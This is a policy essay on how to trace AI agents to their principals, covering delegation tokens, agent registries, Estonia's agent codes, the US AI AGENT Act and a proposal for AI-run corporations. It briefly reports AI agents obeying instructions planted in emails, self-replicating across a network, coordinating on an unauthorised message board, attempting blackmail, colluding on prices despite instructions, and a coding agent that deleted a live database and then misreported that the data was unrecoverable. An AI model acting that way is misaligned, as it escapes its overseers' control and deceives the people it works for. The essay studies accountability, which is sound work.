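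The agent sends Calder its order with the tokens. Calder's software checks the signatures, confirms that the delegation refers to this manager and this agent, looks up whether the delegation is still valid, and compares the order with the limit. The software would accept an order for $180,000 but reject the earlier $6 million order, so no court would have to decide whether Calder should have noticed the mistake.

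If the manager loses confidence in the agent and revokes the delegation, any supplier that checks it will refuse the next order. A supplier that doesn't check may still accept one. South and colleagues acknowledge that the full procedure is slow, because a user may have to sign in separately for each service. Presenting the tokens without the full procedure is quicker, but the supplier can then be less sure that the tokens are still valid. Revocation also comes too late for valves that have already shipped.

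The tokens would probably also change the legal position. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be bound by what an outsider reasonably believes the agent may do, even if the principal never agreed to it. South and colleagues expect sellers to rely less on this doctrine once they can check an agent's authority directly. Calder could more easily hold Norwood to an order within the limit, but would find it harder to argue that it reasonably believed the agent's authority went beyond the limit it could have read.

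All this depends on someone writing down limits that a machine can check. A machine can't check an instruction like "Keep the factory supplied through the winter," so South and colleagues would have a language model turn it into fixed rules about which accounts, files and websites the agent may use. The manager would approve the rules, and ordinary software would enforce them. They prefer rules about resources to rules about tasks because resources are easier to list. They concede that a manager may miss a mistake in the translation, and that people who receive too many approval requests stop reading them. Rules about resources also would not have stopped the false post about Calder's valves, because an agent with permission to post on a trade website can post something untrue.

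Linking an agent to a manager also doesn't prove that the manager has authority to commit the company. South and colleagues allow the link to the human to be as slight as an email account, which could leave Calder, like CSX, with proof of a connection to a company but not of authority to buy. *Provable Authority* (2026) tries to solve this by checking each deal against the company's own record of which employees and agents may commit it to what. Its protocol also reserves part of the company's spending limit before each deal goes through, so two agents cannot both spend the last $200,000.

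### The privacy objection and the August 2026 design

Every check reveals information to someone. In the purchase above, the identity provider takes part in each login and could follow a customer's agents from one service to the next, a risk that South and colleagues acknowledge. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) argues that agents could expose people more than web browsing does. Someone who sees a person visit airline websites learns that the person may be travelling. An agent's instructions might also disclose that the traveller has a medical condition, cannot pay more than a certain fare, and is going to a job interview that must be kept from an employer. No single company needs all of that information, but companies that could match one agent's identifier across their services might piece it together. Flanagan adds that a service can often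 establish that an agent has authority without learning who gave it.

The usual reply is to use identifiers that outsiders cannot link to one another. In August 2026 the Center for AI Safety and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield held a workshop for twenty-five people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the system that the participants designed. A principal registers its agent with an independent registry, and the agent receives pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, meaning that each counterparty sees a different one. Calder and a rival supplier therefore could not tell by comparing identifiers that they had dealt with the same agent. Hadfield and colleagues liken the identifier to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets the registry trace the owner.

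The registry also holds an agent profile, which names the principal, sets out what the agent may do and who approved it, and includes a "bill of materials" listing the agent's models, the tests they have been through and the company that supplies the agent. Depending on the industry, the profile might also briefly describe the agent's goal.

A counterparty chooses how much identifying information to ask for. A bookshop selling a $20 paperback could ignore identifiers, and a more cautious seller could confirm only that one exists. A bank could insist on the principal's name and proof of authority before it moves a large sum. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data in escrow and release it only through due process of law after the agent had caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start setting up this system with existing and proposed standards, without new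 legislation or a new government body.

This is a good answer to the worry about matching across services, but it does little when the order itself identifies the buyer, for example through a delivery address. It also concentrates the risk in a database linking agents to their users, which Chan and colleagues warn could be exposed by a security breach or an overreaching government. They expect pressure to attach more information to identifiers once they exist, especially information that seems to predict fraud. As a result, some users could unfairly lose access to services.

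Pairwise identifiers also have a safety drawback. Chan and colleagues imagine a malfunctioning agent that spams discussion forums and overloads websites. Several services report the same identifier to the host, which investigates and may shut the agent down. If every service sees a different identifier, those reports look unrelated until the registry links them. The registry would therefore have to handle complaints as well as names, and would learn more about each agent. These drawbacks seem acceptable for consumers' agents, but they are harder to justify for a company's purchasing agent, whose owner already has to publish a name and address to trade.

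### How Calder would unmask Norwood

The unpaid invoice is the easier case. Calder was about to ship $200,000 of valves on credit, so it had good reason to ask for the principal's name first. If it did, it has an ordinary debt claim against a company it can find. If it confirmed only that the agent had an identifier, it must go back to the registry with that identifier and evidence of the debt. Hadfield and colleagues describe counterparties tracing an agent by sending a request to the registry, but also escrowed data that is released only through legal process. They don't specify which route applies when a counterparty seeks a principal's name over a late payment.

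The false post is harder to trace, because Calder never dealt with the sub-agent that wrote it and so has no identifier for it. The trade website may have one, but would probably want a court order before handing it over. American claimants already identify anonymous human posters in a similar way, by suing an unnamed defendant and asking the court for a subpoena. The sub-agent's identifier would not match the one on the valve order, so Calder still could not tell that the same company was behind both the order and the post. It would then have to take the identifier to the registry or the escrow holder, perhaps with a second court order. The record would name Norwood if the sub-agent had its own registration, but if it was working under the purchasing agent's registration, the registry would have to follow that link first.

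Calder knows whom to sue only after this search. It fails if the website never asked for an identifier or didn't keep it, if the registry accepted false details, or if no court available to Calder has jurisdiction over the registry.

The most common failure is probably that a website never asks an agent for identification, since the workshop's design makes checks optional. A company that sells on credit protects itself by checking. A trade website loses little when an agent defames a valve maker on its pages, so it has little reason to make its users go through a check for Calder's benefit. Optional identification therefore works much better for people who choose to deal with an agent than for strangers the agent harms, which is one reason some advocates want a legal duty to register.

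### What the standards of late 2026 prove

By late 2026, companies had several partial systems for tying an agent's actions to a principal, but no common one. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that many people give an agent their own password, which makes the agent's actions hard to tell from the user's. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. Within a single company, OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE, a protocol that gives identities to pieces of software, already provide much of this.

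Consumers' agents are harder to tie to a principal, because a shop has little or no control over how they identify themselves. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but NIST describes the work as in its early phases. The Alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, acknowledges in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it is still unresolved who is on the other end of an agent's transaction and how to confirm it.

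Standards for delegation between organisations are also unfinished. According to the OpenID Foundation's *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI*, current frameworks can support agents that work within one organisation or help users reach their own data, but work poorly when authority passes through networks of connected agents. The Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, is writing an extension for acting on someone else's behalf. In June its members also approved working drafts on what a system should do when an action needs approval first and on how to control an agent's access to tools (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

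NIST's own project is at an earlier stage. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper in February 2026 and received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The centre's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), still invites comments on whether a demonstration would be worthwhile. The concept paper concerns agents that businesses run, so even a successful demonstration might not help a shop with an unknown customer's agent.

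Payment companies have moved faster. *Provable Authority* describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, records a user's approval as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, and returns a receipt. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have a protocol that standardises how agents check out, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, instead gives each agent an entry in a public registry on the blockchain that links to a file describing the agent. It also has registries for customer feedback and for checks on the agent's work.

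| System | What a successful check proves | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 with OpenID Connect | An account holder gave this software access within stated limits | The holder's legal name, unless the provider verified it; the holder's power to bind an employer |
| Google's AP2 | A user's key signed a mandate for this transaction | That the signer had authority from the company; that the agent chose sensibly within the mandate |
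| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The merchant is dealing with an agent that the scheme recognises | That the agent is following its user's instructions |
| ERC-8004 | Whoever controls a certain blockchain key controls this agent's entry | The name and address of the person who holds the key |

AP2 would give Calder the best evidence in a dispute over whether Norwood approved a purchase, but it has had a weakness that could let someone replay an old approval when many requests arrived together. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues, who tried to prevent this by adding a rule that each mandate works only once. ERC-8004 is the least useful of the four to a claimant because Calder cannot serve court papers on a blockchain key, though a long record of satisfied customers may persuade Calder to trade with an agent. None of the payment protocols would apply to the false post.

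### Copies, forks and sub-agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical homeowner in 2030 who lets an agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in other agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist. Another, which authorised one of the proposed connections, went by the name of a particular Claude build, and nobody will admit to running it.

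Under the rules that Chan and colleagues suggest, each copy would have its own identifier linked to the original, and the records could outlast the agents if the hosts kept them. If any of the other systems had run a signature check, it might have exposed the unclaimed agent's name as false. Copying is a smaller problem for finding the responsible party (thin identity) than the story suggests, because if all eighteen agents lead to the same homeowner, an investigator can tell whose they were without knowing which of them acted. It is a bigger problem when agents from different principals combine into one system. Chan and colleagues would give the combined system a new identifier linked to its parts, which would leave an investigator with several principals and no indication of whose agent did the harm.

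Forking happens when a user returns to an earlier point in an agent's history and continues from there in two directions. Chan and colleagues would give each branch its own identifier and a link to the common ancestor. An agent that the user saves and later reloads would keep its identifier, so that its past incidents stay linked to it.

These rules work as long as the host does the copying. A user can paste an old agent's history into a fresh session, which breaks the link, or run a program at home that combines two hosted agents without either host noticing. Hosts could look for similarities between a user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and perhaps suitable only where the stakes are high. Hadfield and colleagues say a protocol must be able to trace an agent's ancestry whether the agent exists for twenty milliseconds or twenty years, but they do not explain how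 to do this.

Sub-agents raise the same problem when different companies host them. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a user sets up an agent to make scam telephone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents with several different hosts. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's identifier with the record of its call. After victims complain, the police use the identifiers to trace the calls to the hosts, then to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues make only a modest claim for identifiers in this case, since the police might trace internet addresses instead, though more slowly. The scammer can also choose hosts that issue no identifiers.

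In Norwood's case, the sub-agents should inherit limits as well as a name. South and colleagues suggest that an agent receiving a task should restate its permissions in a structured form for either the user or the first agent to approve. If the first agent approves them, though, the safeguard depends on the same software whose mistakes it is supposed to catch. NIST points to draft "transaction tokens", which would carry the original authority down the chain and narrow it at each step. These would be safer, provided every company in the chain accepted them.

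### Stolen credentials

Many agents carry API keys or bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them and so don't prove who is using them. According to NIST, people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Proof of possession partly solves this by requiring the agent to also sign each request with a secret key that it never sends, so a thief who copies a token from a log cannot use it. Short expiry times limit the damage from thefts that this doesn't prevent. In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidance on protecting tokens.

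Proof of possession does not help if the thief copies the whole agent, including its secret key. It also does not help when an attacker hijacks a running agent by planting instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Norwood's agent then signs the attacker's order with its own valid key, and an order within the limits passes every check, although the spending limit caps the loss.

The record would then strongly implicate Norwood. Chan and colleagues worry that innocent users in this position may lack the expertise to show what went wrong, and they argue that an identifier should not be the only evidence in an investigation. A court would do better to treat the identifier as a reason to ask Norwood for its records than as proof that Norwood placed the order.

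### Agents that present no identifier

A malicious user has good reason to omit the identifier or borrow someone else's. Chan and colleagues compare borrowing to an adult buying alcohol for a minor, where the ID check succeeds but the alcohol goes to someone else. Their main solution is to give identified agents advantages. A service could process unidentified agents' requests more slowly, and require identification only for large payments or for access to telephone calls and messages. Website encryption spread in a comparable way, after browsers began to warn users about sites without it.

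People who run agents on their own computers have no host to issue an identifier. Unless they have an easy way to get one, they would lose access to services or have to move to a hosted agent. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that gives websites free security certificates. This would preserve access for hobbyists, but a certificate that anyone can get automatically reveals little about its holder.

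Agents shut out of ordinary payment systems might turn to cryptocurrency, which has no identity layer and no way to reverse a transaction. Hadfield and colleagues propose that developers train their models to refuse cryptocurrency transactions unless a human explicitly instructs them to proceed. This could restrain an agent that strays from its task, but not one working for a criminal, who can give that instruction.

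A service that requires identifiers from agents must also be able to recognise an agent. An agent that uses a web browser with its user's password looks much like the user, and the usual tests for telling humans from software become less reliable as AI improves. Stricter tests would require human visitors to prove that they are human, so even people who do not use agents would lose some privacy and convenience.

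## Proposals to register AI agents with a public authority

The workshop's design lets any website ignore identifiers, so it does little for strangers whom an agent harms. Some supporters of identification therefore want the law to require that each agent and its responsible party be registered in a record that courts, officials and counterparties can consult. Gillian Hadfield argued for this in a magazine article and later in a paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

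### The argument from company registration

Hadfield argues that highly autonomous AI agents will need public, durable and traceable identification, as other market participants do, because trade depends on being able to hold the other party to account. Calder, for example, ships valves before Norwood has paid because it could sue Norwood for the debt. Company registers exist partly so that claimants know whom to sue, but an AI agent can increasingly do what a business does without appearing in any register.

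The comparison with an unregistered business is the weak point in this argument, because Norwood already appears in a company register with a known address. Calder only lacks a way to trace the agent to that entry. Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, answers that tracing an agent to a human is probably neither cheap nor easy, and that people enforce a rule less often when enforcing it costs more. Calder might pay lawyers $10,000 to find out who owes it $200,000, but a shop that an agent has cheated of $900 would not, and a deployer who knows this has less reason to be careful. A register that met this need might be little more than a table linking each agent to a person or company that other registers already describe.

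The government registers that people cite as models for AI serve different purposes. A company register mainly helps those who chose to deal with the company. A vehicle register also helps strangers, since a pedestrian can note the licence plate of the car that hit them. American registers of medical devices and pesticides chiefly serve regulators, who need to know what is on sale and who makes it. An agent register would have to help both trading partners and strangers, because Calder's unpaid invoice resembles a company's debt, while the false post is closer to a hit-and-run. But an agent with no identifier would be harder to spot than a car with no plate, because it can pass for a human user.

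### The duty to check

Registration achieves little if unregistered agents can trade anyway. Hadfield would therefore require anyone dealing with an AI agent to check its registration, just as employers must check that a new worker may work in the country and banks must check that a business is registered before opening an account for it. Officials would then have less need to hunt for unregistered agents, because an agent that nobody will trade with is worth little to its owner. In a parallel proposal for registering the most advanced AI models, Hadfield adds that such a duty also reaches foreign developers, who would have to register their models to sell in the country. The same reasoning applies to foreign agents.

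Arbel and colleagues suggest how a government might enforce the duty. A business that failed to check an agent's credentials could share liability with it, banks and payment companies could refuse to serve unregistered agents, and anyone who presented fraudulent credentials could face civil and criminal penalties. Their register would list a new kind of company run by AI agents, but a government could use the same penalties with a simpler register.

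If shared liability made the trade website in Calder's dispute pay part of Calder's loss for letting an unregistered agent post, the site would have a strong reason to check that agents are registered. Hadfield's version of the duty might not have this effect, because it covers those who transact with an agent, and a website may not be transacting with everyone who posts on it. American federal law also shields websites from most claims over what their users publish, so Congress would probably have to make an exception.

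### Public and private registers

Hadfield accepts that private registers could develop, but thinks they can manage only relations among their members and between the parties to a transaction. Calder never joined any scheme that the trade website belongs to, so the scheme's operator may owe Calder nothing. Private registers also tend to fragment the market, so a claimant might have to approach several before finding the one that lists the agent.

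This position is in slight tension with the August 2026 workshop design, which Hadfield and colleagues present as workable without new legislation. The two are compatible if the voluntary scheme is only a first step. But only the law can impose a general duty to check, and strangers would benefit most from one.

A register would identify whom to sue, but it would not determine whether the claim succeeds. Hadfield's proposal works whether the law makes users or developers liable or makes agents legal persons, but it needs a rule on liability. In 2024 Hadfield predicted that courts would struggle to hold people responsible for strange acts by their agents, because liability usually depends on what someone should have anticipated. Herbosch's view that a defendant need only foresee the category of harm makes this less worrying. Still, if Hadfield is right about the courts, with only a register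 Calder could identify Norwood but would lose its claim.

### Limited liability as a reward

In *Agents, Inc*, Kevin Werbach (2026) would rather attract deployers to a register than force them into it. Registration would create a new legal object, much as filing the right papers creates a company. That object would fall into one of three tiers according to risk, with more legal consequences at each higher tier.

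Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration, as Blycha and colleagues describe it, also records the agent's purpose, the deployer responsible for it, the data it may use and how autonomous it is. In return, the deployer gets legal protections. Full registration requires a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims. A program on a blockchain would hold the bond. Full registration also requires a Ricardian contract, a legal agreement that both people and software can read, for resolving disputes.

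The main incentive to register is limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose only what they invested. A court could withdraw this protection through veil piercing, which makes owners pay despite the limit. Whether limited liability helps a victim depends on how much money the deployer has. Suppose a deployer, Norwood, posts a $100,000 bond, its agent causes Calder a $400,000 loss, and the law limits Calder's claim to the bond. If Norwood has only $50,000, Calder collects twice what it would have in an ordinary lawsuit. If Norwood has $2 million, Calder collects $300,000 less than it could have in a lawsuit, unless a court pierces the veil. A larger bond would narrow that gap but make registration less attractive to deployers.

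Werbach expects the register to give insurers the information they need to cover agents, which would lead more deployers to register without a government mandate. This seems plausible for companies such as Norwood, which expect claimants to find them and would pay for protection. But a fraudster who expects to stay anonymous has no use for limited liability, so a voluntary register would tend to miss the agents that are hardest to trace. Limiting liability would also still require legislation, because a private registry cannot take away a stranger's right to sue Norwood for the full loss.

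### Agents bound by signed instruments

Blycha and colleagues want the registered documents to control what an agent does as well as identify who is responsible for it. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture registers each agent as a legal object tied to at least one legal person. A founding contract records who created the agent, what authority that person gave it and in what circumstances. Further "smart legal instruments", signed legal documents that software can evaluate, set out the agent's powers. Before each act the instruments govern, each party's software checks the act against them and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a human.

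Norwood and Calder might sign an instrument that lets Norwood's purchasing agent order valves worth up to $200,000. If the agent tried to order $6 million worth, Norwood's software would stop the order or refer it to the purchasing manager, and Calder's software would refuse it if it arrived anyway. Delegation tokens can enforce a similar limit, but both companies would have signed the instrument, so a court would have an ordinary contract to interpret. Werbach's bond, by comparison, helps only after the agent has exceeded its role.

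This control takes a good deal of legal work, because somebody has to draft the agent's powers and agree terms with its main trading partners. That offsets part of the attraction of an AI agent, which is that an employee can write one sentence about the winter and leave the rest to the software. The effort is easier to justify for a bank or a power company than for a pump maker. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions, so for now the case for the architecture rests on its design.

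Blycha and colleagues would let a government run the register itself or accredit a registrar, provided the registrar is independent of every AI operator and deployer, so that officials need not rely on a company's statements about its own agents. The register could be an ordinary database that holds only identities and a basic legal record, and it would not display names or the contents of the instruments. However, a government that adopted the system would depend on Nooriam, the company that develops its protocols, to specify, test and certify them. Blycha and colleagues suggest that a standards body could eventually take over.

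| Proposal | What the register would record | Who must register | What registrants gain | What happens to unregistered agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield | The agent and the person or business answerable for it; the agent's own assets if it becomes a legal person | Anyone whose agent takes part autonomously in transactions | Access to customers and suppliers | Counterparties refuse them, on pain of penalties |
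| Werbach | An identifier; at higher tiers also the agent's function, deployer, data permissions and autonomy | Nobody; registration is voluntary | Limited liability and easier insurance | They can still trade, but their deployers get no protection |
| Blycha and colleagues | The agent, the legal person behind it and the instruments that define its authority; data assets too | Anyone whose agent acts in "consequential activity" | Authority that others can check before each act | Participating businesses refuse them |

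### Registers that list systems and services

Existing AI registers mostly list systems and services, not individual agents. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems to register themselves and the system in an EU database before selling it or putting it into service. Blycha and colleagues point out that nothing links that record to what the system later does, and that most AI agents probably fall outside the high-risk list.

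In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe China's double filing requirement. Providers file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and those that offer generative AI services also file with its provincial offices. The regulator publishes information about the registered services (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

Calder could use either register to find out, at best, which company supplies the model behind Norwood's agent. Regulators can use these registers to see what is on the market, much as they would use a register of medical devices.

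China may go further. In May 2026 three government bodies issued guidelines on AI agents (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, the authorities plan a national platform that would give agents digital IDs, and will require filings for agents in high-risk sectors such as healthcare. The guidelines commit the authorities only to exploring the platform, so it is too early to tell whether a claimant could use it.

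### Estonia's agent code and the American bill

Estonia is closer to registering agents themselves. In June 2026 its prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan to give AI agents identification codes. Under the plan, a person could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing documents or spending up to a set amount (ERR News, *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*, 2026). *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) explains that Estonia is extending its existing systems for identity and delegated authority and does not currently aim to grant agents rights or personhood, although some news reports described the plan as giving legal rights to bots.

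Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that Estonia originally planned to let people and companies register several agents each, but the October draft allowed only individuals to register at first, with one agent apiece. A shared register would link each agent's code to a person, so that authorities could check on whose behalf the agent was acting. No ministry approved the draft by the deadline, and Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, called it incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous. Teige's *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026) reports that the cabinet nevertheless approved a bill on 12 November.

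In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. It would give consumers a right to use AI agents on large online platforms, while regulating the agents to some extent. The June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month. Anyone who offers or operates an agent for use on these platforms would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, and platforms could turn away agents whose providers had not registered. Senator Warner's office (2026) calls this a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents", but the draft would require providers to register, not individual agents.

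The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that, even with registration, the bill leaves open when an agent can legally bind its user and who bears the loss when a properly authenticated agent does something its user never authorised. The bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee.

Neither scheme would have helped with Norwood's valve order. Norwood is a company, so it could not register an agent in Estonia under the October draft, and an order emailed to a valve supplier does not pass through a platform with 50 million customers. Both governments have begun with consumers, which is understandable politically, but sellers most need to know who owes the money when a business buys on credit.

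### Too many agents, too briefly

One objection to registration is that agents are too numerous and short-lived to list. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the evaluation organisation METR found that about 700 agents carried out OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July, and that more than 1,200 had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate. But a single registry entry would have led to OpenAI just as well as 700 separate ones.

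Registering the deployer's main agent, with its sub-agents listed beneath it, therefore seems enough to identify a defendant. Blycha and colleagues propose something like this for military systems. An orchestrating system would have its own entry, and each sub-agent would have a child entry that remained after the sub-agent ceased to exist. Software could create these entries automatically, so the main difficulty with registering many agents is the computing cost.

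The law would still have to define what counts as one agent. Hadfield acknowledged in 2024 that software can run in several places at once, disappear and reappear, but argued that law often draws artificial boundaries, such as by requiring companies to choose unique names and go through a formal process before they dissolve. That answer is good enough for finding the company behind an agent, but less satisfactory if a court wants to punish one agent and leave its copies alone.

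### The burden on small users

Two of the proposals would reduce the paperwork for hobbyists, who have less time for it than a bank does. Warner's draft treats people who operate their own agents as providers, so they would have to register before using the agent on a large platform. However, the Federal Trade Commission could accept self-attestation, the registrant's own declaration that it complies. The Commission or a certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. Arbel and colleagues would require registration only for agents that take "economically significant actions", which should exempt an agent that sorts its owner's email.

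The duty to check an agent's registration could be a greater burden than the duty to register, because it falls on every small shop that an agent visits. Arbel and colleagues compare the check to a card payment, in which the merchant confirms that the card is valid and the bank keeps the cardholder's identity private unless legal process compels disclosure. If agent registration worked like this, a shop's payment company could perform the check, and the shop would never learn the customer's name. Exempting low-value sales would also help, though fraudsters could split a large order into many small ones to avoid the check.

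### Foreign and open-weight agents

Some agents run on open-weight models, which anyone can download and operate without the developer's help. An honest deployer can still register such an agent. States usually require out-of-state businesses to name someone within the state whom claimants can sue, and Hadfield suggests applying the same rule to deployers based elsewhere. A foreign company that wants American customers would have a reason to comply.

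Agents with no reachable principal are a harder case. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, calls an agent "untethered" if nobody can trace it in practice to an accountable person or institution. Its creator may have died or disappeared, or may live in a country such as North Korea that foreign courts cannot reach. Pearson and co-author Cowen have proposed rules for such agents. They admit that untethered agents could avoid the rules with private hardware, stolen credentials and cryptocurrency, so the rules would mostly bind agents that were already law-abiding. Broughel considers this a problem for their proposal, but one that any regulation has.

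This gap matters somewhat less for registration because agents deployed by law-abiding companies can also be hard to trace. Norwood is a legitimate company, but Calder still can't tell that Norwood owns the agent. A register that covered only companies like Norwood would resolve a large share of commercial disputes.

Registration would do much less about agents that spread by themselves. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which an openly available model copied itself to every machine on an eight-machine network in four of five trials, after the researchers had made breaking in trivially easy. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that registration does not prevent such break-ins. They hope that an unregistered copy could not sell its work or rent computers from businesses that check registration, and that its options would shrink as more businesses joined. This is a reason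 to require registration early, before there are many unregistered agents. An agent that registers late also has no record of who authorised its earlier actions.

### False entries

A register's reliability depends on how its entries are checked. Self-attestation costs little, but someone who intends to cheat customers can also lie on a form. Blycha and colleagues would tie each entry to an official digital identity, as Estonia does. This would be harder in the United States because it has no federal digital identity law. American registrars would have to rely on other evidence, such as state driving licences or company filings.

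An accurate entry can also mislead if someone else takes control of the agent. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica warned that registration would not make agents secure without strong authentication and a signing method as secure as an Estonian ID card. Ansper argued that giving broad powers to agents with weaker protection could lower the country's overall security.

Deployers could also truthfully register agents in the name of a company that has no money. Calder would then find the right defendant and still collect nothing. Among the basic features of the three main proposals, only Werbach's bond addresses this directly, and he requires it only at the highest tier. Hadfield would require assets or insurance if agents became legal persons, but a register that only names a principal does not make the principal able to pay.

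## The case for a legal entity run by AI agents

Registration does little to make an agent itself behave better. Supporters of the third view would let some AI agents act through a legal entity with its own assets, which a court could take if the agents caused harm. Arbel and colleagues make a detailed case for such an entity, which they call an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans would own it, and AI agents would run it without continuous human supervision.

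### Thin and thick identity

The case starts from a story about a homeowner whose agents ended up using a defence contractor's network. The agents got in by using default passwords, which the FBI regards as a federal crime.

Before anyone can sue or prosecute, somebody has to connect the agents' actions to a human or a company. Arbel and colleagues call this thin identity. The culprit might not be the homeowner, who is the obvious suspect, but a stranger who manipulated another model into building a network of hijacked computers. That model could have started fifteen small open-source agents, which tricked the homeowner's agent into taking part. Agent identifiers and registers mainly help establish thin identity.

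Thick identity distinguishes one AI agent from another as a lasting actor with coherent goals. It is unclear how many such actors the story contains. The original Claude agent and its seventeen copies could count as one actor, because they began as the same program, or as eighteen, because each had its own assignment and memory. The agents built on other companies' models might be separate actors, or parts of a single actor that used several models.

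A human's body settles most questions of identity. An AI agent has no equivalent, since one conversation may move between chips in several data centres, and whole swarms of agents can form and disband within minutes. A copy of an agent may include only the model, or also its instructions, or the entire history of its work. If an agent acquires a new model, new instructions and new memories over a year, it is unclear whether it is still the same agent. Inspecting the model doesn't help much, because researchers cannot reliably read an agent's goals from the billions of numbers inside it.

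Arbel and colleagues would draw the boundaries between AI agents according to their goals. Following an idea of John Locke's, they treat beliefs and aims as belonging to one agent if they work together to produce its actions. This approach suits deterrence, because a penalty deters an agent only if it interferes with that agent's goals. But the number of agents then depends on facts that nobody can observe directly, so they want a legal arrangement that would sort agents by their goals without anyone having to inspect those goals.

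### The argument for sanctioning agents directly

The argument has five steps:

1. Principals cannot foresee or watch everything their agents do.
2. Capable AI agents pursue goals, which may differ from their principals' goals.
3. A sanction that costs an agent resources can change what it does.
4. A sanction works only if it falls on the agent that misbehaved, so the law needs a stable target.
5. A legal entity that holds the agent's assets supplies one.

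Arbel and colleagues support the first step by comparing AI agents with employees. If a Walmart employee went on a killing spree, it would be perverse for the law to hold only Walmart liable. Walmart can screen and supervise its staff, but the employee knows what he is planning and can choose not to do it. Norwood is in a similar position. It could review every message its agents send, but it would then save little by using them.

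This is true, but Norwood could ban public posting or choose a more careful agent without foreseeing a particular false post, and strict liability would give it a reason to do both. The first step therefore shows only that some harm will remain after principals have taken every precaution worth taking. Insurance could compensate the victims of that harm, so sanctioning agents is worthwhile only if it would prevent some of it.

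The second step relies on how developers train AI models. A new model has learned to predict text and has no other particular aim. The developer then rewards it for good answers, and the model generalises from those rewards in ways the developer cannot fully check. Arbel and colleagues compare it to a puppy that learns not to urinate in the living room but still does so in the bedroom. Further training on problems with checkable answers rewards persistence. When a Norwood employee types a sentence about the winter, the agent's behaviour will depend on that sentence, all this training, the developer's instructions and whatever the agent finds as it works.

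There is good evidence that AI agents can behave in ways nobody wanted. Arbel and colleagues cite simulations in which models attempted blackmail, and trading agents that learned, without being asked, to push up a share's price and then sell. They also cite a coding agent that deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes and then wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable. But the database case may have been a mistake with no goal behind it. A penalty that might arrive next year can influence an agent only if the agent's goals extend that far, and unwanted behaviour alone doesn't show that they do.

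By a goal, Arbel and colleagues mean a tendency to act in complex ways that bring about a certain result. They make no claim about feelings, and they note that even bacteria change course when the nutrients around them change. An agent that tries another tool when the first one fails is adapting to its circumstances, and the law can alter those circumstances. This is a fair answer to the objection that the proposal treats software as if it had desires and fears, but only experiments can show whether penalties change what AI agents do.

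### Evidence on how AI agents respond to penalties

Arbel and colleagues propose that the risk of losing resources can deter an AI agent, and they call this the resource constraint thesis. Whatever its goal, an agent needs computing power to run and usually money to get anything done. If a court takes those resources away, the agent is less likely to reach its goal, so a capable agent that knows of the risk should avoid conduct that might lead to a judgment against it. Blycha and colleagues, by contrast, write that a sanction after the event has "no demonstrated effect" on an AI agent's next act.

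The thesis now has some experimental support. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which two AI-run firms repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce. The firms could collude by specialising in different goods. With no rules against this, severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of runs. Banning it in the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. In a third version, separate software monitored the market and imposed penalties from a public rulebook when it found evidence of coordination, without rewriting the agents' decisions. Severe collusion fell to 5.6 percent of runs. Each version had 90 runs across six combinations of models.

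A second study found that written bans are weak. In *Position* (2026), agents built on the DeepSeek-R1 model set prices for competing firms and tended to collude without any explicit agreement, even when instructed not to.

By contrast, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that letting AI agents pay to punish one another did not increase cooperation, regardless of model size. The experiment used a public goods game, in which four players decide over ten rounds how much to contribute to a shared pot. Among humans, the option to punish often raises contributions. Poor targeting may partly explain the different result, since some agents punished the most conspicuous contributor from the first round, but a model that directed its punishment at low contributors showed no gain either.

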